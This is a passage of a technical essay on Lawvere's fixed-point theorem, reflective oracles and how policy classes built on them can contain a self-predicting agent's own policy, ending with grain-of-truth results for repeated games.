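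If B contains only left and right, the function that swaps them has no fixed point, so no set of agents can include every policy defined on that set. The missing policy is to do the opposite of what the other agent does when that agent meets itself. With true and false in place of left and right, the same argument gives Cantor's theorem that a set has more subsets than elements. *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020) also lists the unsolvability of the halting problem among the consequences.

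Now let B instead be the interval from 0 to 1, with each number read as a probability of going left. Swapping left and right sends p to 1 − p, and this map has the fixed point 1/2. In fact, every continuous map f from the interval to itself has a fixed point, because f(p) − p is at least 0 when p is 0 and at most 0 when p is 1, so it must be 0 somewhere in the interval. Lawvere's theorem therefore no longer leads to a contradiction if we consider only continuous policies.

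Requiring continuity excludes some policies. The agent in the prize environment goes left with certainty if p is at most 1/2 and right with certainty otherwise, so its rule has a jump and no fixed point. A comment on Garrabrant (2017), *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, makes a similar point about Matching Pennies, where the best response jumps when the other player's probability passes 1/2. Agents with continuous policies cannot play that response exactly.

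### The converse problem

Lawvere's theorem leaves open whether there is a topological space X with a continuous surjection from X to [0,1]^X, the space of continuous functions from X to the interval. Scott Garrabrant posed this question in a post, and it became known as the converse Lawvere problem. If X is a space of agents, continuity means that a small change to an agent changes its policy only slightly, and surjectivity means that every continuous policy belongs to some agent.

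X may not exist even if Lawvere's theorem does not rule it out. Trimble's *Cantor's theorem for posets* gives an example using ordered sets, with order-preserving maps in place of continuous ones. The ordered set 0 ≤ 1 has three order-preserving maps to itself, which are the identity and the two constant maps. All three have fixed points, so Lawvere's theorem does not rule out an ordered set Y with an order-preserving surjection onto the order-preserving maps from Y to 0 ≤ 1. Trimble nevertheless proves that no such Y exists.

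Garrabrant's problem also has partial negative results. Garrabrant credits Sam Eisenstat with a proof that the correspondence between agents and policies cannot be one-to-one and continuous in both directions. If it could, Lawvere's construction would choose a fixed point for every continuous map of the interval, and the choice would vary continuously with the map. This is impossible because fixed points can jump when a map changes gradually. In the discussion of the problem, David Simmons ruled out all metric spaces if policies have to be uniformly continuous, meaning that the input precision needed for a given output precision is the same everywhere. For any proposed collection of such policies, one can construct another policy that needs finer input precision. Simmons extended the result to merely continuous policies on a family of spaces that includes all Euclidean spaces.

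McCallum states a negative answer for every space on which the function space has a suitable topology, but the proof does not establish this. The proof requires a continuous map from the interval to itself that has no fixed point in a certain model of RCA₀, a weak formal system that corresponds roughly to computable mathematics. Such maps exist for a square but not for an interval, because RCA₀ proves the intermediate value theorem, which implies that every continuous map from the interval to itself has a fixed point.

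McCallum also proposes a positive result that gives the set of agents two topologies, a finer one for agents as owners of policies and a coarser one for agents as inputs to policies. This argument has a problem as well. McCallum says it makes no essential use of contractibility, the condition that one can continuously shrink the space of outputs to a point. Without that condition, the argument would also apply to a circle and imply that every rotation of a circle has a fixed point, which is false. Garrabrant had proposed the circle as a quick test for attempted constructions. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) describes McCallum's results without reproducing the proofs. The topological problem appears to still be open.

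Outside classical mathematics, a set X can map onto the set of all functions from X to the interval [0, 1]. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) constructs a topos, a mathematical universe with its own logic, in which the law of excluded middle and the axiom of countable choice both fail. In this universe, the natural numbers map onto the set of all infinite sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. Each such sequence is a function from the natural numbers to the interval, so X can be the set of natural numbers.

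The construction starts from a sequence of real numbers that Joseph Miller discovered. Cantor's method can compute a number missing from the sequence, but which number it finds depends on how the terms are written. Miller's sequence contains every number between 0 and 1 that a program can compute from it, provided the program computes the same number however the terms are written.

Computability can also replace continuity in the study of agents. In *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, Sam Eisenstat (2017) gives programs access to a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can also consult it. With this oracle, a single program can reproduce any function from the natural numbers to probabilities that such programs can compute, given the function's number on a list.

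## How can a machine ask about its own output without contradiction?

If a machine can ask an oracle what it will output, it can then output something else, which makes any definite answer wrong. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoid this with an oracle that answers questions about probabilities and may answer at random in borderline cases. Such an oracle can answer questions about any machine that consults it, including the one asking.

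### The definition

The machines here are programs that can flip coins and consult the oracle. On a given input, a machine outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. A query is the question of whether a machine T outputs 1 on input x with probability above p, where p is a rational number between 0 and 1. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each call uses fresh randomness, so the same query may get different answers. We write O(T, x, p) for the probability that the oracle O answers 1.

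Let u be the probability that T outputs 1 on input x, and v the probability that it outputs 0, when T's own queries go to O. In the form that Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, gives, O is reflective if for every T and x there is a number q such that

- u ≤ q ≤ 1 − v,
- O(T, x, p) = 1 whenever p < q,
- O(T, x, p) = 0 whenever p > q.

At p = q, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability.

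If T is certain to halt, u + v = 1 and the first line forces q to equal u. For a machine that outputs 1 with probability 3/4, the oracle must answer 1 at the threshold 0.74 and 0 at the threshold 0.76, and at exactly 0.75 it may give either answer. If T might run forever, u + v is below 1 and q can lie anywhere from u to 1 − v. The oracle must still answer 1 at every threshold below u, and it must answer 0 at every threshold above 1 − v because T outputs 1 with probability at most 1 − v.

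For machines with more than two possible outputs, Wyeth and colleagues use a separate q for each symbol and require these numbers to sum to 1. Otherwise a machine that never halts could have q = 1 for three symbols at once.

### The machine that contradicts its oracle

Suppose T asks the oracle whether T itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. T needs its own source code to ask this, and Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs can obtain their own source code. T always halts, so q = u. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, then T outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

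| Probability r that the oracle answers 1 | Probability that T outputs 1 | Answer the definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Always 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Any |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Always 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Always 1 |

Only the middle row is consistent. A fixed answer of 1 makes T output 0, so the answer should have been 0, and a fixed answer of 0 fails in the same way. A biased coin fails too, because it moves T's output probability away from the threshold, and away from the threshold the oracle has to give a fixed answer. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*.

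Repeating the query doesn't let the machine contradict the oracle. Suppose the machine makes the same query twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, the machine outputs 1 with probability (1 − r)². This equals 1/2 when r is about 0.293, so the oracle has to answer 1 with that probability. In the diagonal argument's prize environment, the agent's rule jumped when a known probability passed 1/2. The machine here receives only the oracle's random answers, not r itself, so its output probability changes continuously with r.

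Some queries have several consistent answers. If a machine outputs whatever the oracle answers about it at the threshold 1/2, then r can be 0, 1/2 or 1. Two reflective oracles can therefore disagree about a machine that always halts, so agents that use reflective oracles to reason about each other need to share one. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate players, but consider it sensible for a self-predicting agent, which can use the same oracle to model itself and its environment.

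### The same idea in logic

Two years earlier, a similar construction had appeared in logic. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because one could then write a sentence that asserts its own falsehood. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a way around this by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) Their language contains a function P that assigns probabilities to its own sentences, including sentences about P. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, it satisfies a reflection principle:

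if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the example of a sentence G that amounts to "P(G) is less than 0.3".

- If P(G) were below 0.3, the principle would give probability 1 to the statement that it is below 0.3. That statement is G, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above 0.3, the principle would give probability 1 to the statement that it is above 0.3, which contradicts G, so P(G) would be 0.

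Hence P(G) is exactly 0.3. The function P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but only probability 0.3 to the statement that P(G) is below 0.3. The corresponding machine asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above 0.3, then outputs the opposite of the answer. A reflective oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3.

According to *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015), Fallenstein first used truth predicates to model agents that predict each other, and Christiano then suggested replacing the logic with Turing machines. In Fallenstein's first version with machines, the oracle answered 0 about any machine that did not halt under every possible oracle. A later rule left the answer partly open for such machines, which made Solomonoff induction with an oracle much simpler to define.

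### Why reflective oracles exist

The definition is circular, since u and v depend on O. *Reflective Oracles* proves that an O satisfying it exists, using the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, the same theorem used to extend a policy class by one policy.

The proof starts from an arbitrary guess about the oracle and all the machines. The guess gives each query a probability that the answer is 1, and each machine an estimate of the probability that its output is 1. Here a machine includes the current contents of its memory, so after one step of computation it counts as a different machine. We then revise the guess by these rules:

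1. If the estimate for a machine is above the threshold in a query, the new probability of the answer 1 is 1. If the estimate is below the threshold, the new probability is 0. If they are equal, any probability is allowed.
2. If a machine's first step is to halt with output 1 or 0, its new estimate is 1 or 0.
3. If its first step is an ordinary computation, its new estimate is the old estimate for the machine that results.
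4. If its first step is a coin flip or an oracle call, its new estimate is the average of the old estimates for the two machines that can result, weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes.

The guesses form a compact convex set, because each one is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The permitted revisions of a guess form a non-empty convex set, because the rules either fix a number or leave it free. The graph is closed because estimates that converge to a value above a threshold are eventually above it themselves, and from then on the first rule requires the answer 1. So the theorem applies, and some guess is among its own permitted revisions.

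In that guess, the estimate for each machine serves as q. By induction on t, q is at least the probability that the machine outputs 1 within t steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within t steps. As t grows, these bounds become u ≤ q ≤ 1 − v. For a machine in an endless loop, the third rule only requires each estimate to equal the next one, which any constant satisfies. Wyeth and colleagues extend the proof to larger alphabets by making each estimate a probability distribution over the symbols.

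### Recovering a probability without running the machine

A single query yields one bit, but a machine can find q to any precision by binary search. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle answers 0 at the threshold 1/2, 1 at 1/4, 0 at 3/8 and 0 at 5/16, so q lies between 1/4 and 5/16. Each query halves the interval, so twenty queries determine q to within about a millionth. If a threshold equals q, the answer may be random, but q is an endpoint of both halves, so the search still converges to it.

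Wyeth and colleagues stress that this procedure uses only the description of T and never simulates it. Two players that run each other's programs never finish, but both finish if each instead makes twenty queries about the other. The search approximates q but never establishes its exact value.

### Machines that may never halt

Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and runs forever with probability 0.3. The definition allows any q from 0.5 to 0.8. If the oracle's q is 0.6, binary search finds 0.6, which amounts to assigning a third of the missing probability to 1 and the rest to 0. The probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 are called the completion of T. The completion depends on the oracle, and the same oracle may complete two machines differently even if they have the same output probabilities.

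A second machine can produce outputs with exactly these probabilities and be certain to halt:

1. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time.
2. It narrows down q by binary search as it goes.
3. Once the random number is clearly below or above q, it outputs 1 or 0 respectively.

This works even if T itself never halts.

Leike and colleagues use a looser definition that lets the oracle randomize at every threshold between u and 1 − v. Repeated binary searches can then end at different points, and the completion uses their average. The looser definition slightly simplifies some proofs, but it covers only two output symbols, and Wyeth and colleagues say it is hard to extend directly to more.

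Completion matters because no program can list exactly the machines that always halt. A program can easily list all machines, and a reflective oracle gives each of them proper probabilities, which other machines can estimate by consulting the oracle. Kusum notes that a reflective oracle's class contains a predictor that dominates the whole class and has probabilities computable with the same oracle. A stronger deterministic oracle only moves the problem of prediction up a level, as in the arithmetical hierarchy. This is why researchers build policy classes on reflective oracles.

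### Computing a reflective oracle in the limit

The fixed-point proof does not show how to find a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues show that at least one is limit-computable, using a search through finite approximations. They list all queries. At stage k, a candidate approximation assigns each of the first k queries a probability that the answer is 1, rounded to a multiple of 2^−k. The search tests a candidate by running the machines in those queries for k steps, over all possible coin flips, with the candidate supplying the oracle answers.

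The test slightly lowers the probability of each oracle answer to allow for rounding and counts unfinished runs as having no output, so the output probabilities it finds are lower bounds. A candidate fails if these bounds contradict one of its answers, for instance if they put a machine's probability of outputting 1 above p and the candidate does not answer 1 with certainty at p. If a candidate passes, the search looks for a finer one close to it that also covers the next query. If none passes, it backtracks.

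An infinite chain of passing candidates exists, because rounding the values of any reflective oracle produces one. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the search backtracks to each stage only finitely often and eventually settles on such a chain. The limit of the chain is a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to any finite number of output symbols by adding tests that ensure the values of q sum to 1.

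An ordinary computer can run this search and be stopped at any time to give its current answers, but there is no way to tell whether they are close to the final ones. A machine that has produced no output in a million steps might output 1 on the next step, and the search may then have to revise its answers about that machine and any machine that asks about it. The number of candidates also grows quickly, and for only ten queries it exceeds 10^30 at stage 10.

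No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a machine could estimate the probability r that the oracle answers 1 to the query about that machine at the threshold 1/2. It could do this to within 1/3 without consulting the oracle, then output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Because the machine is deterministic, r must be 0 or 1, and an error of less than 1/3 is small enough to tell which. The machine therefore outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction.

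Only some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues show that every probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle, because an oracle can assign any output probabilities to a machine that never halts. For example, if a machine loops forever on every input, some reflective oracle gives it q = 1 on inputs that encode halting programs and q = 0 on all others. A single query at the threshold 1/2 then solves the halting problem. But Leike and colleagues prove that no single machine can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle.

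A reflective oracle always solves a problem easier than the halting problem, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named consistent guessing. Given a program that returns true, returns false or never halts, the task is to give the program's answer if it has one and any answer otherwise. The post *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves the claim in its title. A commenter on the post adds that some reflective oracles are "low", meaning that the halting problem for machines that use the oracle is no harder than the ordinary halting problem.

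### Oracles for a limited set of queries

Small systems of queries are more tractable. *Reflective Oracles* considers n queries about machines that consult the oracle only on those same n queries, at most B times each. The paper turns this system into a game with n(2B + 1) players. For each query, one player chooses 1 or 0. The payoff for 1 is the probability that the machine outputs 1, and the payoff for 0 is the threshold p, so the player prefers 1 exactly when the oracle should answer 1. The remaining players supply independent copies of these choices so that a machine can repeat a query. In any Nash equilibrium, the players' probabilities of choosing 1 are consistent answers to the queries, so any algorithm that finds equilibria will find such answers. The machine that contradicts its oracle makes one query once, so its game has three players.

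The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* sketches an oracle that answers correctly only about machines with short running times. Limiting each machine separately to polynomial time isn't enough. A machine could simulate a long program for a while and, if it didn't finish, ask the oracle about a copy of itself with an exponentially longer time allowance. Each machine in the resulting chain would stay within its own limit, but the chain would find the output of any program that halts. The post therefore puts one limit on the whole chain, covering both running times and query lengths. Only finitely many queries then matter, and the oracle may give any answer to queries beyond the limit.

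The post calls these oracles explicitly computable, although no full reflective oracle is computable. These results are consistent because a machine that computed the oracle's answers for itself would exceed the limit, and the oracle need not be right about such a machine. One commenter says the existence proof is not rigorous but expects it to work. The post also argues that a single query can reveal whether any of exponentially many random strings would make a program accept, so computing the oracle's answers is likely to take a lot of computation even for modest limits.

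## Does a class built on reflective oracles contain the agent's own policy?

A class built on reflective oracles contains the agent's own policy as long as the agent and the class use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove this by defining the class, constructing a dominant self-model inside it, and using the oracle to pick the better of two actions. Leike and colleagues had done much of this in 2016 for classes of environments and agents with two actions. Meulemans and colleagues also show that reflective oracles solve the problem for Self-AIXI, and one of them says they did this work without knowing of the other proof.

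### The class and its list

Given a reflective oracle O, a policy belongs to the class P_O if some machine with access to O reads the history, halts with probability 1, and outputs each action with the probability that the policy gives it. Every computable policy is in P_O, since a machine can ignore the oracle. P_O also contains policies that find another member's probabilities by binary search and base their actions on them.

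To put a prior on the class, we need a list of its members. We can list all machines, each completed by the oracle. If a machine always halts, completion doesn't change it, so every policy in the class appears on the list. For each completion, some machine that always halts can sample from it, so the list contains only policies in the class. Many policies appear more than once, which does no harm because their weights add up.

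P_O also contains, for each of its members, the variants that were missing when we extended a class by a single policy. Kusum proves that, for predictors of binary sequences, any predictor that a program can compute from one member's predictions is also a member. The same reasoning applies to policies.

### A dominant self-model inside the class

Self-AIXI needs a self-model ζ that dominates P_O. Some priors make this easy. For example, the nth machine on the list can have weight 1/(n(n + 1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and sum to 1. A machine with access to O can approximate the weighted average ζ to any precision, because the machines after the nth have a total weight of only 1/(n + 1). Therefore ζ is in P_O.

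Researchers in this field usually prefer priors that favour simple policies, such as one that gives each policy a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes the policy. These weights add up to less than 1, and a program can approximate them only from below, by finding shorter and shorter descriptions.

Let S(h) be the weighted sum, over all policies in P_O, of the product of the probabilities that each policy gives to the actions in h. The predicted probability of action a after h should be S(ha)/S(h). A machine can approximate both sums from below, but this gives no lower bound on the fraction. For example, if the current bounds are 0.1 for S(ha) and 0.2 for S(h), their ratio is 1/2, but it drops to 1/4 if the bound on S(h) later rises to 0.4 while the bound on S(ha) stays the same. A machine can sample from probabilities that it can approximate from below,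 but it cannot sample from the predicted probabilities.

Wyeth and colleagues get round this by replacing the denominator. They define a machine Q, and ζ is the policy that results when the oracle completes Q. Write Z(h) for the product of the probabilities that ζ gives to the actions in h. On input h, Q does the following:

1. It obtains its own source code, again by Kleene's recursion theorem.
2. It finds Z(h) by asking the oracle about Q's completed probabilities on earlier parts of h.
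3. For each action a, it approximates S(ha)/Z(h) from below.
4. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs a with probability S(ha)/Z(h). If these probabilities sum to less than 1, Q runs forever with the remaining probability.

Q needs its own source code because the denominator depends on the completed version of Q. This doesn't lead to an infinite regress, because Q consults the oracle about itself but never runs itself, and the queries in the second step concern only shorter histories. Binary search finds completed probabilities, so Q can approximate the denominator Z(h) to any precision, unlike S(h). Z(h) is never zero because the class contains the fair coin, which gives every action sequence positive probability.

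Dominance follows in two lines. Completion can only add to the probabilities of a machine's outputs, so

ζ(a | h) ≥ S(ha)/Z(h), and therefore Z(ha) = Z(h) · ζ(a | h) ≥ S(ha).

One term of S(ha) is π's weight times π's own product, so ζ dominates every π in the class, with π's weight as the constant. The probabilities in the fourth step sum to S(h)/Z(h), which the inequality also guarantees is at most 1.

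Suppose the sum covers only the two policies from the first worked example, which go left with probability 3/4 and 1/4, and that each has weight 1/4 instead of 1/2. At the first step, Q outputs left with probability 1/4, outputs right with probability 1/4 and runs forever with probability 1/2. The oracle may complete this so that left has any probability from 1/4 to 3/4, say 0.6. For two lefts in a row, the weighted sum is 1/4 · 9/16 + 1/4 · 1/16 = 5/32. After a first left, Q therefore outputs left again with probability (5/32)/0.6, or about 0.26. So ζ gives two lefts a probability of at least 0.6 · (5/32)/0.6 = 5/32, and the same bound holds for any other completion.

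With such weights, ζ gives every history at least as much probability as the weighted sum of policies does, and any excess depends on the oracle. ζ is then no longer exactly a weighted average of policies, but Self-AIXI needs only this dominance.

A dominant member can encode the whole class. Kusum takes a dominant predictor of binary sequences and changes its forecasts after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, so that each changed forecast stores one forecast of another member. No sequence passes through more than one of these histories, so the change lowers the probability of any sequence by at most a factor of 3, and the new predictor is still dominant. A program can then compute every member of the class from the new predictor's forecasts. It is an open question whether the usual dominant predictor already has this property.

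### One query to compare two actions

Now that ζ is in the class, the agent has to find the action with the highest value. It can approximate each action's value to any precision by following all possible histories for m steps and ignoring everything after that, which contributes at most γ^m. This takes a lot of computation. If γ is 0.9, an error below 0.01 requires 44 steps, and with two actions and two percepts there are more than 10^26 histories of that length.

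Approximation alone can't settle ties, so the agent needs the oracle for this as well. For two actions, left and right, Wyeth and colleagues construct a machine that outputs "left" with probability

(1 + value of left − value of right) / 2

and outputs "right" otherwise. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, goes left if the answer is yes, and goes right if it is no.

If left is worth 0.6 and right 0.5, the machine outputs "left" with probability 0.55, and the oracle must answer yes. If the values are swapped, the probability is 0.45 and the oracle must answer no. A single query gives the right answer with certainty even if left is better by only 10^−100. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer, possibly at random, but both actions are then equally good. With more than two actions, the agent compares each one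 in turn with the best so far.

The agent therefore always takes an action with the highest value, without finding out whether there was a tie. But it has no control over how it breaks ties, and it may be unable to follow a rule such as "go left whenever the values are equal". Leike and colleagues note that a deterministic optimal policy always exists, but that a machine with the oracle typically cannot compute it.

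Wyeth and colleagues first use this comparison to show that P_O contains an optimal policy for any environment whose probabilities a machine with access to O can approximate. Self-AIXI is a simpler case because it maximizes only over the next action.

### From a known list of environments to an oracle for both

The resulting theorem about Self-AIXI (Theorem 30 in the paper) assumes that a program can approximate the mixture environment ξ without an oracle. Under that assumption, P_O contains a dominant ζ and a possibly stochastic policy π_S that always takes an action with the highest value under ζ and ξ.

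The assumption limits the choice of environments. One suitable class M is all environments with finitely many states and rational probabilities, since a program can list these and average over them. But no program can list all environments with approximable probabilities, for the same reason that no program can list all machines that always halt. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a mixture of all environments with approximable probabilities, and Wyeth and colleagues call the theorem "somewhat less interesting" for this reason.

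The remedy is to treat environments like policies, by listing all machines and letting an oracle complete them. The oracle used so far can't do this, because it completes every machine to a probability distribution over actions, and an environment has to produce percepts. Letting environments consult this oracle would not help, since environments that might never halt would still be incomplete. A second oracle for percepts would have to answer questions about machines that consult the first, and vice versa, so one could not construct the two separately.

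Wyeth and colleagues instead use a single typed oracle. For each machine and input, it has two sets of completed probabilities, one for actions and one for percepts, and each set sums to 1. Each query names a symbol, whose type determines which set the oracle uses to answer. If a machine outputs a percept when it should produce an action, the oracle treats it as not having halted. The existence proof hardly changes. The estimate for each machine becomes a pair of distributions instead of one, and the set of all such estimates is still compact and convex.

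With a typed oracle, the class of environments can be listed and has a dominant member, just like the class of policies. By Theorem 31, if ζ and ξ are dominant members of the two classes, then P_O contains some π_S for them. The proof is again the comparison of action values, and both ζ and ξ can now be approximated with the same oracle.

P_O therefore contains a matching π_S for any lower semicomputable prior weights and any discount factor that a program can approximate, so the designer can use the same class for many agents. The policy we added by the fixed-point theorem suited only one agent.

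### The prize environment again

Environments that can consult the oracle can also query it about the agent's self-model ζ, so the class now contains a version of the environment that defeated every computable ζ by rewarding the less expected action. After each history, this environment queries the oracle on whether ζ gives left a probability above 1/2, then rewards right if the answer is yes and left if it is no. Suppose that the agent knows this environment, which the proof of Theorem 31 also covers, and that γ is again below 1/2.

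Whenever ζ's probability of left differs from 1/2, the oracle's answer is certain, so the agent takes the action to which ζ gave less than 1/2. On each such step, ζ incurs more than one bit of log loss, while π_S, which gives that action probability 1, incurs none. Because π_S is in the class, ζ dominates it. If the dominance constant is 2^−10, ζ's total loss can exceed π_S's by at most 10 bits, so the expected number of such steps is at most 10.

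At all other steps, ζ gives left a probability of exactly 1/2. The agent's own probability of going left must also approach 1/2, since otherwise the loss of ζ would again exceed that of π_S by too much. The agent randomizes only at exact ties, so the oracle's answers to the environment must make the two action values equal. The theorem implies all this for every reflective oracle. The oracle can meet these conditions because it has some freedom in completing the machines that make up ζ and in answering queries at exact thresholds.

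A deterministic agent could not do the same, because its policy would again fall outside the class by the earlier log-loss argument. So in this environment, P_O contains a stochastic π_S but no deterministic π_S.

### Between computable and limit-computable

P_O is larger than the class of computable policies, whichever oracle we choose, because it contains the self-model ζ, which learns to predict every computable sequence of actions. By Putnam's argument, no computable predictor can do this.

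In the other direction, the result depends on the oracle. If O is limit-computable, then so is every policy in P_O, including π_S, whereas AIXI's own policy may not be. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar point about a version of AIXI built on reflective oracles, which a randomized program can approximate more closely the longer it runs.

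Some limit-computable policies remain outside the class. With two actions, consider a deterministic policy that at step t takes an action to which the tth policy on the list gives a probability of at most 0.51. A program can find such an action in the limit by starting with either action and switching whenever its estimate of the chosen action's probability is above 0.51. Because the estimates converge, it switches only finitely often. This policy can't be the nth on the list for any n, because its action at step n would then have a probability of 1 and also of at most 0.51. So P_O lies strictly between the computable and the limit-computable policies whenever O is limit-computable.

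Other oracles give other classes, and every policy belongs to at least one of them. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether the classes for all reflective oracles share any policies beyond the computable ones.

### How much depends on sharing the oracle

An agent's behaviour can depend entirely on which reflective oracle it uses. Suppose every reward is 1/2, whatever the agent does. The two actions then always have equal values, so the oracle's answers at ties determine every action, and any answer at a tie is correct. *Reflective Oracles* proves that if we fix an oracle's answers to some queries in advance, we can still find answers to all the others that satisfy the definition for those other queries. So for every infinite sequence of lefts and rights, some reflective oracle makes the agent follow that sequence.

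There are uncountably many such sequences, but the class built on any one oracle is countable. If an agent broke ties with one oracle and used the policy class of another, that class could easily lack the agent's own policy. The theorems avoid this by using the same oracle for the self-model, the environment model and the choice of action.

This requirement is fairly harmless for a single agent, because one designer specifies all three. The real environment doesn't have to consult the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues expect convergence results to hold as long as the real environment belongs to the class of environments, which includes every computable environment.

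The requirement is much harder to defend with several agents. Wyeth and colleagues consider whether it could describe people. They argue that people should model others as having roughly as much computing power as themselves. Because that power is limited, people must at some point stop reasoning about each other's reasoning, and a reflective oracle is one model of how they stop. They think the existence of limit-computable reflective oracles makes this "at least distantly plausible". But their results about games assume that all players use the same oracle, and they find it hard to see what could justify that assumption. More speculatively, they suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for subagents within one cognitive architecture.

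The comparison with culture supports only part of what the theorems need. A convention about which side of the road to drive on settles one kind of tie, but agents that share an oracle agree on the answer to every query, including queries about situations none of them has met. Separate agents could reach this agreement by running the same program that computes the oracle in the limit, but somebody would have to give them the program, and they would still have to wait for it to converge.

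### Arbitrary completions and unlimited computing

The prior also contains some arbitrary behaviour, because it gives positive weight to machines that never halt, and their completed policies depend entirely on the oracle. The oracle also distributes any probability missing from Q, so in the two-policy illustration the agent's first forecast could be anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4.

Dominance limits how much the oracle's arbitrary completions of other machines can harm prediction, because the bound on log loss depends only on the weight of π_S. But the agent acts on its predictions from the first step, and an early action can determine which later histories it sees. The completions can therefore have lasting effects on behaviour even when the agent's predictions of its own actions become accurate, and that accuracy does not by itself show that the agent acts well.

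No finite computation carries out the whole construction. Before each action, a program can run a fixed number of stages of the search for a limit-computable oracle, but it then follows an ordinary computable policy. Like every computable policy, that policy is in P_O. It is not π_S, because it maximizes value under an approximate, computable self-model, and the diagonal argument against computable self-models also applies to this self-model.

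Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", though they hope that limit-computability will lead to practical methods. Wyeth and Hutter consider unlimited computing power the main limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle, and a serious one. They say it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent improves its own program and so becomes better at improving it further. An agent that can already compute anything the oracle allows has no obvious use for a faster version of itself.

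The post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* suggests that oracles for short-running machines could probably support a finite counterpart, a reflective version of AIXItl. AIXItl is a variant of AIXI that considers only programs up to a given length and running time. The post does not construct this reflective agent.

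## Why do the impossibility theorems of game theory not forbid this?

Game theorists met the same circularity in the 1990s, when they asked why players would reach a Nash equilibrium. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gave an answer for games that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected discounted payoff. If everyone's beliefs give positive weight, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, they contain what Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth. The players then learn to predict each other, and their play comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small ε by switching strategies.

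A grain of truth implies absolute continuity, so the players' forecasts merge with the true probabilities. Players who predict correctly and respond optimally are nearly in equilibrium, except that they may be wrong about how the others would react to moves that nobody makes. Kalai and Lehrer change what the strategies prescribe after those moves to match the players' beliefs, which leaves actual play almost unchanged.

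The theorem does not explain how players acquire such beliefs. As with the two players who model each other, a policy class that works for both players must already contain best responses to mixtures of its own policies. Self-AIXI's policy class must meet much the same condition, although Self-AIXI maximizes only over its next action.

Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own strategies and are uncertain only about the others, while Self-AIXI has to learn its own. A self-predicting agent also has no reason to surprise itself. The earlier diagonal argument needed an artificial environment that rewarded the agent for its less expected action. In Matching Pennies, an opponent who wants to win creates the same incentive.

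### A class that contains its own best responses

Kalai and Lehrer's example is a small class for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let γ be 1/2 and each player's reward be as follows.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.1 |

The grim-trigger strategy g_t cooperates until step t or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The strategy g_∞ never defects first. The class contains g_∞ and every g_t.

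For any prior over this class, a best response is also in the class. Once someone has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best reply is to defect too, which earns 0.1 a step instead of 0. Before that, the only possible history of each length is one in which both players have always cooperated, so the player only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first. Each possible decision corresponds to a strategy in the class. The best response to g₅, for example, is g₄, which earns a reward of 1 just before g₅ would have stopped cooperating. The best response to g_∞ is g_∞ itself, because cooperating forever is worth 0.6 and defecting immediately is worth 0.55.

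Two Bayesian players with beliefs over this class therefore have a grain of truth. They either cooperate forever or both defect from some step on.

Leike and colleagues point out that the class loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. With the rewards above, the best response to tit-for-tat is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection. This earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is worth 2/3, compared with 0.6 for constant cooperation and 0.55 for constant defection. No strategy in the enlarged class does this, because a grim trigger never goes back to cooperating and tit-for-tat never defects first.

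This can happen even when the player is uncertain about the opponent. Suppose tit-for-tat has prior weight 0.99 and the grim triggers share the rest. Against tit-for-tat alone, defecting is better than cooperating by about 0.03 at the first step, and returning to cooperation is better by about 0.12 at the second. The remaining 1% of the prior is too little to reverse either choice, so the best response still lies outside the class.

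### Nachbar's theorem

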